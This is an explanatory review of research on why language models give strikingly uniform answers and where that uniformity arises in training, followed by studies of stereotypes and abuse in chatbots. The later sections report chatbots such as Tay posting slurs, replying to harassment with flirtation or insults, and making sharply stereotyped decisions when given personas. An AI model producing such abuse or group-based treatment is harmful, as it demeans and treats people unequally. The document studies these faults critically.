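*CogGym* (2026) found that repeated runs of a model on the same question varied much less than different people's answers did. This finding is useful to a researcher who wants one model to stand in for a crowd, but less useful for judging whether the model is unusually repetitive, because one person who answered the same question ten times might not vary much either.

### The One-Word Census

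Parikh asked for answers so short that a program can tell whether they are the same without using embeddings. The October 2026 version of *The One-Word Census* sent 105 models the same 96 requests, eight times each, and collected 78,348 valid answers. Most of the requests name a category, and one just says "Pick a word". The program ignores capital letters and punctuation, merges singulars with plurals, and treats known variants such as "T-rex" and "tyrannosaurus" as the same answer.

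A model's score is its average surprisal measured against all the other models. For each answer, the program computes

surprisal = −log₂ [(times the other models gave it + 1) ÷ (number of their answers + number of different answers)]

The added 1 prevents an answer that no other model gave from getting an infinite score. If the other 104 models gave 832 answers and there were 20 different answers in all, a unique answer would score about 9.7 bits. If a model's average score is one bit higher, its answers are typically half as likely among the other models' answers.

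In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. Oak made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, hammer 95 per cent for tools and rose 92 per cent for flowers. The top answer's median share across categories was 58 per cent, and its lowest was 23 per cent, for honesty as a virtue. When the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. How common a word is in ordinary text doesn't explain such choices, since "serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words the models gave.

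Asking for one word could itself make the answers more alike, so Parikh also ran the requests without that limit and took the first answer in each reply. The share of "oak" answers barely changed, from 94 to 95 per cent, and the share of "rose" answers fell from 93 to 85 per cent. Names were an exception. When asked for a painter in one word, the models most often answered Picasso, but in free replies they most often named Vincent van Gogh first, whose name fits the one-word format less well.

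Small or obscure models do not explain the pattern either, since the 87 models from major developers were slightly more concentrated than the whole group. Their share for "serendipity" was 49 per cent. Scores for individual models ranged from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft.

A model can score high because it consistently prefers an unusual answer or because its answers are scattered. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, while much of WizardLM-2's apparent originality disappeared when Parikh set the temperature to 0. Scores also depend on how a provider runs its model. Some models let users turn off reasoning, which is the intermediate text a model writes before it answers. Of 25 such models, 22 gave more conventional answers with their default settings than with reasoning off. The average score was 1.54 bits by default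 and 2.10 bits without reasoning.

When models did not give the most common answer, they usually gave the same alternative. Mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup, Tesla 95 per cent of the inventors other than Edison, and broccoli 83 per cent of the vegetables other than carrots. Someone who asks a second model in the hope of a different answer will often get the same one, and otherwise will usually get the second most popular.

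### How the census compares with people

Psychologists have asked people in the United States to list members of categories, and one published set of these lists covers 20 of the census's categories. Parikh compared the models' answers with the first item on each person's list. On average, the top answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The largest gaps were in categories with an obvious textbook example. Oak was the first tree listed by 31 per cent of people, but it made up 95 per cent of the models' answers.

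The models also rarely gave the second most common answers among people. When asked for a fruit, 14 per cent of people named an orange first, but the models did so in only 3 of 828 answers. Tomatoes made up 11 per cent of people's answers for vegetables and 0.2 per cent of the models', though a model might reasonably leave them out because they are fruit.

People's answers were more concentrated than the models' on occupations, by one percentage point, and on countries, by a wide margin. When asked for a country, 66 per cent of people named their own, the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices over Japan, France, Canada and others, with no country above 31 per cent. The participants agreed because they lived in the same place, and a sample from many countries would presumably have produced many different answers. The models' answers to this question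 were more varied than the students', but no closer to what the students said.

The human figures need some caution because the participants were American undergraduates in about 2004, and a broader group would probably vary more. They wrote down as many examples as they could, whereas each model gave one word, and the first item on a list may differ from a single considered choice. The two requests were also worded differently for six categories, which can matter a great deal. Diamond made up 30 per cent of the models' answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88 per cent when they had to name "a precious stone". Parikh reran those six categories with the original wording on 44 models. The 20 shared categories also favour obvious examples more than the full set does, so the figure of 69 per cent is too high for the census as a whole.

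The comparison also mixes a model's repetition with agreement between models, because each person answered once and each model eight times. Parikh therefore gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories for which full human figures exist. The top answer then took 75 per cent of the models' votes and 34 per cent of people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. At least one person had given the answers that received 92 per cent of the models' votes, so the models mostly used a small part of the human range.

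### Whether models are growing more alike

Studies that follow models over time disagree, partly because they use different measures. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, measuring the embedding distance (1 minus the similarity) between answers from different developers' models. On the test of unusual uses for an object, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 queries from Infinity-Chat, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They took one answer per model for each request and left the effect of answer length to later work.

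Qiu and colleagues found a similar fall in embedding distance, 10 per cent between 2024 and 2026, across five families of models whose weights anyone can download. But the sentence-by-sentence distance, which had agreed better with human judges, rose by 9.6 per cent over the same period. Differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. The trend within models was clearer, with answers by the same model becoming more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. The models were small and varied in size and design, so these trends may not hold for the largest assistants.

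In the census, answers from the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families became more conventional from one release to the next. Claude's did too until its fifth generation, when several models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave less conventional answers. When Parikh compared only models of similar size, no overall trend remained across the six main families.

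## Which part of the training data the sameness comes from

Two studies from 2026, one of single words and the other of whole stories, found that word counts did not explain the models' favourites. Both tested the simplest explanation for all the oaks and rivers, which is that a model repeats whatever is most common in its training corpus. The idea was reasonable to test, because pretraining does push a model towards the proportions in its corpus.

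### Common words and common answers

Parikh compared the census answers with a list of word frequencies drawn from several large collections of text. If models chose words by frequency alone, the top answer in a category would usually be the most frequent of all the words that models gave there. This was true in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common in text as "carrot", but it made up 4 of 828 answers for vegetables, while "carrot" made up 92 per cent. Parikh also calculated that if a program drew answers in proportion to their frequency, the models' top answer would get 12 per cent of the draws on average, compared with its actual average share of 63 per cent.

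The test's design favoured the frequency explanation. The program could choose only among words that at least one model had given, and the count for a word with two meanings included both, so "rose" the flower benefited from "rose" the verb. Within a category, more frequent words did tend to get more answers (the average rank correlation was 0.30), but frequency doesn't determine which word gets the most.

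A better test than overall frequency would count how often each word in the training text answers a request such as "name a vegetable". A language model learns what follows a particular stretch of text, and "potato" may be common in recipes but rare after such a request. The closest substitute for that count is what people say when asked, and their top answers were on average about half as dominant as the models'. Copying people's answers would therefore explain part of the concentration, but probably not all.

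### Elias in the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace a storytelling habit to its source. The four models they tested were a version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They gave each model five requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words. These were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations, including keeper and clockmaker, and "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2 per cent of the stories.

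OLMo made the tracing possible because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. Hamilton and Mimno used a classifier to pick out the fiction in these data and counted the words there, as well as in 2,700 English-language novels from 2007 to 2021. These are some of the rates per million words:

| Word | Models' stories | Novels | Web fiction (pretraining) | Stories (post-training) |
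|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in the novels, and 46 times as common as in the post-training stories. For the names, the post-training stories come closest to the models' stories, but only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or about 4 per cent, contain any of the 11 words. If the models learned the habit from the post-training stories, they greatly amplified it.

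The share was higher in the later, smaller datasets, rising from 3.0 per cent of the stories used for instruction tuning to 8.0 per cent of those used for preference training and 10.9 per cent of those used for reinforcement learning. This suggests that the later stages may contribute to the sameness, but the count is incomplete. Where the data contained a pair of stories, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred one. Preference training works on the contrast between the two, so its effect depends on whether Elias appears more often in the preferred stories than in the rejected ones.

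Many of the other post-training stories were fan fiction about games, cartoons and Japanese media, and some were toilet humour or adult material. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves the lighthouse as a safe choice. A simpler reason may be that people who request fan fiction usually name the characters, so the resulting stories teach a model little about which name to use when the user gives none. If most lighthouse stories answered bare requests such as "Write a story", they could make up far more than 4 per cent of the examples that teach a model what to write when a request gives no details. The count does not separate bare requests from detailed ones, and it covers only OLMo's data because the developers of the other three models do not publish theirs.

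### A favourite already in the base model

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that the base model already gives certain answers a high probability and that post-training mostly brings them out. The researchers tested this with metaphors, using the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1. They fine-tuned it on 950 general example answers and 30 metaphors, which taught it to answer in the form "time is a …". None of the 30 metaphors was about any of the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used an image the researchers planned to look for.

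They then asked the fine-tuned model for 100 metaphors on each topic. For most topics, one image was clearly the most common: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. On average, the top image made up 39 per cent of the answers on a topic. Since the river was not in the fine-tuning examples, it must have come from pretraining.

Next, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor about each topic to the examples and retrained the model from scratch. They repeated this several times with different metaphors.

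| Image in the added metaphor | Its share of the answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| The model's favourite for that topic | 48–92% |
| Its sixth most common image | 1–12% |
| A food, such as "time is a sandwich" | 0% |

The only answer to "Write a metaphor about time" among the examples compared time to a sandwich, and the training program went through the examples 14 times. A model that simply copied its examples would have answered "sandwich" every time, but this one, surprisingly, still compared time to a river in 48 per cent of its answers.

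When Fortier and colleagues repeated the sandwich metaphor in the fine-tuning data, the model began to use it after 5 to 7 copies among about a thousand examples, whereas one copy was enough to strengthen the river metaphor. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify an answer the model already favours but not introduce a new one. Their result doesn't fully support this, because 5 to 7 copies did introduce one. They consider even a single copy a generous test, since models converge on many answers that never appear in post-training data.

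The opening "Sure! Happy to help." also brought out favourites without any further training. Given only the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the base model compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. With the opening added in front, 87 per cent of its answers compared time to a river. The base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 also converged after this opening, but they called time a thief, in 85 and 76 per cent of answers respectively. In the sample answers from OLMo 3 after post-training, time is a river, so a base model's favourite is not always the one that users end up with.

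The text before the request can also spread the answers out again. Llama's base model chose the river 82 per cent of the time after three well-known metaphors, but only 27 per cent after three less conventional ones, when most of its other answers were spread over 26 different images. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) also found that base models gave very different spreads of answers depending on the preceding text. After instruction tuning, the answers closely matched one of those spreads, which they call the seed. Preference training then concentrated probability on a few peaks within it. If this holds generally, the base model supplies several possible sets of favourites and instruction tuning selects one.

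Fortier and colleagues' injection experiments cover five topics and one small model, with about a thousand examples, whereas developers use millions. A base model may also have seen plenty of chatbot text, which is now common on web pages. The words "Sure! Happy to help." could lead the model to continue as a chatbot would and use the same clichés. Fortier and colleagues suggest that exposure to such text may be why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge. A favourite that exists before post-training could therefore still come from another company's assistant. Fortier and colleagues did not search the pretraining corpora for the source of the favourites, but a preliminary check suggested that frequency alone did not predict them.

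### The mix of post-training examples

The choice of training examples also affects how varied a model's output remains. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied three versions of OLMo 3 built from the same base model. The first, Think, was trained on 2.3 million worked solutions, all written by two other models. Instruct started as a copy of Think, taken after instruction tuning, and was then trained on 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning or preference training.

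Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to stories, and measured the average embedding distance between them. The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
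| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Because Instruct started from Think, its own instruction tuning raised diversity from 38 to 62 per cent of the base level. More training on example answers can therefore restore some diversity. Preference training then removed most of the gain, and the two versions finished with nearly the same diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of examples affects when diversity disappears more than how much is left at the end.

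The comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources. Instruct's examples also left out the written reasoning and added calls to outside software, and its training started from a model that had already lost most of its variety. A controlled test would train two copies of the same base model, one on examples from two sources and the other on examples from ten, and keep everything else the same.

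Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, changed the data more directly. They fine-tuned four small assistants on people's answers to three large surveys and measured the probability that two answers to the same question would match. This probability is the sum of the squared shares of each answer, so a 60/40 split gives 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the four models typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's. After fine-tuning on enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. In a second experiment, with solutions to programming problems, some models started out more varied than people, and fine-tuning made them less varied.

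Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. This divergence is how far the model's average loss exceeds the lowest loss possible on such data. If it is 0.01, the probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model that fits its examples closely must therefore be about as varied as they are. The sandwich experiment doesn't contradict this, because a single example is far too little for a close fit.

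Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. Suppose a base model solves a sum correctly in 9 of 16 attempts and gives a different wrong answer in each of the other seven. Training that corrects these errors makes the answers much more alike. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers. The rest of the loss came from removing wrong answers.

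| Task | Loss that remains among correct answers | Loss from removing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83% | 17% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 36–43% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% | 62% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% | over 90% |

The two programming tests give quite different results, so no single figure describes how much of the loss is harmless. Stories have no correct answer, so the harmless share can't be calculated for them. The stories by Think and Instruct were 63 per cent less diverse than the base model's, but a language model acting as judge preferred them in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety in its stories and won only about half of its comparisons with the base model.

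Karouzos and colleagues also made Think answer without its usual written reasoning, but this did not restore the lost variety. In the census, most of the models tested with and without reasoning gave less conventional answers without it. Those models offer users both modes, whereas Think was not trained to answer directly. The two studies also measured different things. Turning off reasoning may help with some models, but it does not work for all of them.

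### Raters who like familiar text

A third explanation concerns the people who judge the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after the prompting remedy it proposes, point to psychological research showing that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters favour the more typical of two equally good replies, the reward that guides preference training includes a bonus for being typical:

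r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply and r_true is the reply's real quality. π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a reference model, such as the base model, gives to the reply, and α is the strength of the raters' bias. The full version also has a term that depends only on the prompt and doesn't affect the result.

Preference training of this kind also penalises the new model, π, for moving away from the reference model. It looks for the π with the highest value of

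average reward − β × KL divergence of π from π_ref

where β is the strength of the penalty. This divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's replies. Putting the reward and the penalty into one average gives

−β × average of log[π(y|x) ÷ (π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β))]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible π is therefore

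π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The bonus for typical text contributes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which equals π_ref^(α/β). Multiplying it by the π_ref already there gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Among equally good replies, the last factor is the same for all of them, and the new probabilities depend only on π_ref^(1 + α/β).

Suppose that two equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that α is twice β, so the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216 and 0.064, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.23. With an exponent of 10, they would be about 0.98 and 0.02. A slight preference for the familiar among raters is enough to cause this shift, even if they don't think the first joke is better, because the jokes tie on everything else. If the replies were single words, an exponent of 3 would have the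 same effect as sampling at a temperature of one third, but here the change is in the model's weights.

To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had marked as equally correct. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1's largest base model, and at 0.65 with another base model, GLM-4.5. A reply one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful. They also checked four collections of preference judgements, one labelled by GPT-4 instead of people, and found that five base models gave the preferred reply the higher probability in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, where chance would be 50.

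The bias seems real, but we can't tell from these figures how strongly it narrows a model's output. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so their estimate of 0.57 has to be divided by the number of tokens in the reply. If β is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for a one-token reply but only about 1.06 for a reply of 100 tokens. Clumsy writing also tends to have a low probability, and the pairs were matched only on correctness, so raters may sometimes have preferred the clearer reply rather than the more familiar one. The formula also applies only to training with this penalty, which OLMo 3's reinforcement learning doesn't use.

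### What changes at each stage

All three explanations allow the base model to have favourites. They differ over what makes those favourites so dominant. If raters' taste were the main cause, the big change should come with preference training. Parikh looked for it by giving the census to saved copies of three models from each stage of their training. Each copy answered every request 20 times, and the table gives the share of answers that matched the top answer among the 105 census models:

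| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

In every row, the largest change comes from instruction tuning, which happens before any rater has compared two of the model's answers. In Tülu, preference training even moved the answers slightly away from the common choice. This counts against raters' taste as the main cause of the sameness, at least for one-word answers.

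Preference training contributes more to sameness in longer answers. When Fortier and colleagues put 100 open-ended queries to four models, the answers were already very similar after instruction tuning. But in the 8-billion-weight Tülu model, preference training then raised the average embedding similarity from 0.71 to 0.80. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, Instruct lost 23 points of diversity at the same stage. Raters' taste could also affect a model before its own preference training. Some of Instruct's example answers came from GPT-4 and related models, which had already been through preference training, and a model that learns from those answers may pick up the effects of the raters' bias. None of these experiments tests whether this happens.

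Part of the first step in the table arises because base models often fail to answer the request at all. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities that the base models gave to the most common census answers, about six per category. The base models ranked the top census answer first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. In the largest model, instruction tuning left this figure at 68 per cent but raised the top answer's share of the probability among the candidates from 44 to 58 per cent. This fits Fortier and colleagues' account well, although the base models ranked a different word first in the other 32 to 44 per cent of categories.

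A few hundred instruction-tuning examples may have been enough to make "serendipity" a favourite word of OLMo 3.1 32B. When Parikh asked the base version to pick a word, none of its 199 answers was "serendipity". After instruction tuning it was the most common answer, at 14 per cent, and the later training stages reduced it to 7 and then 2 per cent. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million instruction-tuning examples. In some of these, an assistant uses an invented tool that returns a random word, most often "serendipity" (21 times). But the base model could already have given the word a small probability that 199 answers were too few to reveal, and the two smaller models never produced it at any stage.

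Two versions of DeepSeek's v3 also show how much a model's answers depend on training after the base model. Both come from the same base model, but v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7. Their most frequent answers differed in 40 categories. DeepSeek changed too much between the two versions for anyone to know which change was responsible.

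Parikh proposes a more direct experiment: training an open base model twice, once with the examples that contain "serendipity" and once without them. If the word became a favourite only when those few examples were included, they would be the cause. If it became a favourite both times, the source would have to be in the base model or elsewhere in the post-training data.

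## Stereotypes and abuse learned from human conversation

Prejudice learned from a training corpus is more serious than a habit such as always naming an oak, which is dull but harms nobody. A prejudiced social agent treats people differently, or makes different claims about them, because of the group they belong to.

Offensive language and prejudice are separate faults. A chatbot can swear at everybody without being prejudiced, and it can show prejudice politely by suggesting nursing to women and surgery to men. It is also not prejudiced for an agent to accurately report a difference between groups, such as the finding in several studies that women are more likely than men to evacuate before a disaster.

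A good answer sometimes depends on a person's group. Sex, for instance, can matter to a question about medication but not to one about a parking fine. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, test models with pairs of requests that differ only in race or gender. They first mark the pairs where the answers should differ, so that they don't count sensible differences as bias.

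### Tay and the chatbots of the 2010s

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay in 2016 and took it offline after it posted racial slurs. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) attributes the slurs to the text Tay had learned from. *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) points to adversarial users. The two explanations overlap if a chatbot keeps learning from its conversations, because hostile messages become training text.

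Henderson and colleagues also measured how much abuse the training data for researchers' chatbots was likely to contain. They ran a classifier for hate speech and offensive language on four collections of conversations, then on replies from neural networks trained on the Twitter collection, including one called HRED.

| Text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, politics | 2.38% | 4.50% |
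| Film dialogue | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Twitter | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Ubuntu technical support | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| HRED replies, sampled | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| HRED replies, beam search | 0.01% | 0.21% |

When the dialogue model HRED sampled its replies, it produced abuse at about the same rate as Twitter users. Beam search removed nearly all of the abuse without any change to the network, because it favours the most probable replies, and any particular insult is less probable than a stock reply. A chatbot can therefore seem harmless because its replies are dull, and a different decoding method, such as sampling, would bring the abuse back.

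The classifier mistakenly labelled talk of "killing" a process, which means stopping a program, as hate speech until the researchers corrected for it. The rates also don't show whether a network treats one group worse than another.

### The same message with a few words changed

Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2020) tested chatbots for prejudice directly in *Does Gender Matter?* by sending them pairs of nearly identical messages. They made the pairs by taking messages from Twitter and replacing male words with female ones, such as "he" with "she", or standard English with African American English, such as "this" with "dis". They tested two networks, each trained on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. One composed its replies, and the other retrieved them from a store of 500,000 human messages. Each network answered 300,000 pairs for gender and 300,000 for dialect, and programs scored the replies.

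| Replies to each version | Composing network | Retrieving network |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive, male → female words | 36.8% → 40.1% | 21.1% → 23.8% |
| Strongly negative, male → female words | 0.71% → 1.15% | 1.86% → 1.96% |
| Family words per 1,000 replies, male → female words | 22 → 35 | 138 → 147 |
| Offensive, standard → African American English | 26.1% → 27.1% | 12.4% → 16.4% |
| Unpleasant words per 1,000 replies, standard → African American English | 81 → 134 | 123 → 171 |

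Every measure in the table was worse, or more stereotyped, for the female or African American English version. But little of the offence in the first row came from prejudice. The composing network gave an offensive reply to 37 per cent of messages with male words, and changing those words to female ones added only three points. With 300,000 pairs, even the one-point gap in the dialect test is far too large to be chance, so a gap can be statistically significant and still be too small for a user to notice.

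Liu and colleagues' test doesn't support their conclusion that chatbots talk to women in a less friendly way, because the words they changed mostly concern the people a message mentions, not the person who wrote it. Some word pairs also differ in more than gender or dialect, such as "governor" and "matron" or "very good" and "supafly". The study scored replies with automatic classifiers, and Bergman and colleagues warn that such classifiers can wrongly associate toxicity with African American English and with words that name a group. A classifier may therefore count a reply as offensive only because it picks up the dialect of the message.

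When Liu and colleagues retrained the composing network on a corpus that also contained the swapped version of each exchange, most of the gaps shrank, so much of the disparity probably came from the training data.

Newer tests of this kind add controls for chance. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) gives models descriptions of emergency patients and changes the patient's gender, name or both. One control changes "Keisha" to "Aaliyah", both names of Black women, to see how often a new name alters the decision when the group stays the same. Another sends each of 500 descriptions twice without changing it, because a model can change its answer even at a temperature of 0. A difference between groups counts as evidence of prejudice only if it is larger than the differences found in these controls.

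### A chatbot trained on cleaned data

Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018), in *#MeToo*, tried removing abuse from the training corpus and concluded that this does not solve the problem of abusive replies. They had entered a chatbot in a university competition, and about 4 per cent of its 360,000 conversations contained sexually explicit messages from users. From these messages they wrote 35 prompts, ranging from questions about the chatbot's gender to insults and sexual demands. They sent the prompts to 11 existing systems, including Siri, Alexa and ELIZA, and to a set of adult chatbots for comparison.

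They also trained their own neural network on 20,000 pairs of Reddit messages, after filtering out profanity with a list of swear words and a search for similar messages. Two annotators then sorted all 689 replies into categories such as polite refusal, flirtation and retaliation.

The data-driven systems mostly gave incoherent answers, but some of their replies read as flirting and others insulted the user back. The network trained on cleaned data also gave replies that could be read as flirting. When asked a crude question about its body, it answered "How about you ask me?" Cercas Curry and Rieser took this as a sign that bad behaviour "is not caused by data bias". They attributed it to how people construct meaning from context.

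They have a point about context. Another system in the test, a copy of Vinyals and Le's network, answered "I love watching porn" with "What shows do you prefer". The same reply would be friendly and sensible after "I love watching television", and a network could learn it from innocent conversations. An agent can therefore respond badly to harassment without having seen a bad response to it, by giving a stock reply that doesn't suit the message.

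But the wider conclusion doesn't follow. The filter looked for profanity, and "How about you ask me?" contains none, so flirtatious exchanges could easily have stayed in the training data. Filtering may even have made the replies worse. If it removed an abusive message together with a reply that objected to it, the network lost an example of how to refuse, and a lack of such examples can cause bad replies just as insults in the data can.

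The study also lacked a control, the same network trained on the unfiltered Reddit messages. If, for example, that network had flirted in 30 per cent of its replies and the one trained on filtered messages in 10 per cent, the data would explain most of the flirting, though not all of it. Cercas Curry and Rieser grouped their results by type of system, so their paper gives no separate rate for the network trained on filtered messages.

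Another likely cause is its small training set of only 20,000 examples. Liu and colleagues used more than a hundred times as many. A network trained on so few examples will often produce near-nonsense, which is hard to label as flirtatious or not. The two annotators, both Western women of similar age, had an agreement score of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The evidence supports a weaker claim, that removing profanity isn't enough to make a chatbot respond well to abuse. Bergman and colleagues, including Rieser, later cited the study for roughly this point when they warned developers not to rely only on cleaning the training data. The study also provides little evidence about prejudice, because it didn't compare groups. The researchers could have done so by sending the same prompts to a chatbot with a man's name and to one with a woman's.

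### What models associate and what they decide

Recent models usually pass tests that ask them directly about groups, so researchers look for prejudice in less direct ways. One is a word association test that Bai and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *Could you be wrong* (2025) explains, the model receives a list of words such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen" and has to pair each with one of two names, such as John or Sara. For a test about careers and families, the score is

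score = share of career words given to the man + share of family words given to the woman − 1

A model that pairs words at random scores about 0, and one that follows the stereotype every time scores 1. If the model assigns the man seven of eight career words and the woman six of eight family words, the score is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625.

Most of the models that Bai and colleagues tested made stereotyped pairings even though they passed direct tests for bias. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found the same with seven models, which showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), letting a model reason before it answers reduces some of this bias.

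However, the test makes a model assign "kitchen" to either John or Sara, with little basis for choosing except the stereotype. A model can learn a stereotype without acting on it. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) measured both the association and its effect on decisions in eight models, using some surnames that are common in Chile and others that suggest an elite family.

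In the association test, each model received only a surname and had to divide 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of school. Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones. The gap ranged from 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models then scored candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with the same profile appearing under different surnames.

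The surnames had almost no effect on these scores. In five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, any effect was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, the threshold set in advance for an effect large enough to matter. Llama 4 Maverick showed the largest advantage for elite names, just under that threshold, and had the smallest of the seven association gaps. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was only 0.20, although eight models are too few to rule out a stronger link.

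This is good evidence against treating a word association score as a measure of discrimination. It doesn't show that names never matter, because each profile included four kinds of relevant evidence, which left little room for a surname to affect the result. A model given less evidence might rely on the name more.

Written answers may also vary in ways that a score would miss. Demir and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning improved a model's answers overall but made their quality differ more depending on which group the request mentioned. They trace this amplification during post-training partly to the reward model, a program trained on people's preferences that scores each answer. Their reward model, Skywork, gave the same answer a higher score when the request mentioned a white or male person.

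A fixed bonus of this kind would do no harm, because the training method compares an answer only with other answers to the same request. Scores of 3 and 5 have the same effect as scores of 4 and 6. Harm comes when the reward model gives higher scores to different kinds of answers for different groups, such as a warm tone for one and a direct list for another. Skywork's bonus varied with the answer and was larger for those that the model had written to the white and male versions, so training could lead the model to answer the two versions differently.

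### Stereotypes that appear with a persona

Stereotypes become much stronger when a model has to act as a member of a group. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, had GPT-4o write 100 personas for each of several genders, races and political positions, and then make decisions as each one. These decisions included whether to leave home before a possible flood, and whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber. They measured bias as the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of a given choice. For comparison, they described a decision to the model and asked which group the person probably belonged to, with "unknown" as an option.

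| GPT-4o | Cases with a significant gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 1 of 12 | 8 points |
| Deciding as a persona | 11 of 12 | 55 points |

The differences between personas were often extreme. When the authorities advised against joining a protest, 99 of 100 Asian personas stayed away, while every Black and Native American persona joined. Of 200 conservative personas, 198 chose to be plumbers.

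Much of the stereotyping arises when the model writes the persona. The instructions for the flood scenario asked the model to describe how likely the person was to evacuate, so it had to guess from the person's group and then act on that guess. When the agents had only a name and a group, GPT-4o's gender and race gaps in that scenario were no longer significant. Researchers may therefore find much less bias if they write personas without asking the model to predict the decision.

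Li, Shirado and Das also describe the gaps as an amplified version of real differences. The direction of the gap was right in all six comparisons for which they found enough earlier research, such as women evacuating more than men. But they had no human answers to the same scenarios, and they acknowledge that they couldn't compare the sizes of the gaps. A split of 99 to 0 does look exaggerated, and simulated survey respondents can similarly exaggerate group opinions.

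A small gap between personas isn't always a good sign either, because it can result from uniform output. GPT-3, a much older model, was less stereotyped, with an average gap of only 7 points, because most of its agents made the same choice whatever their persona.

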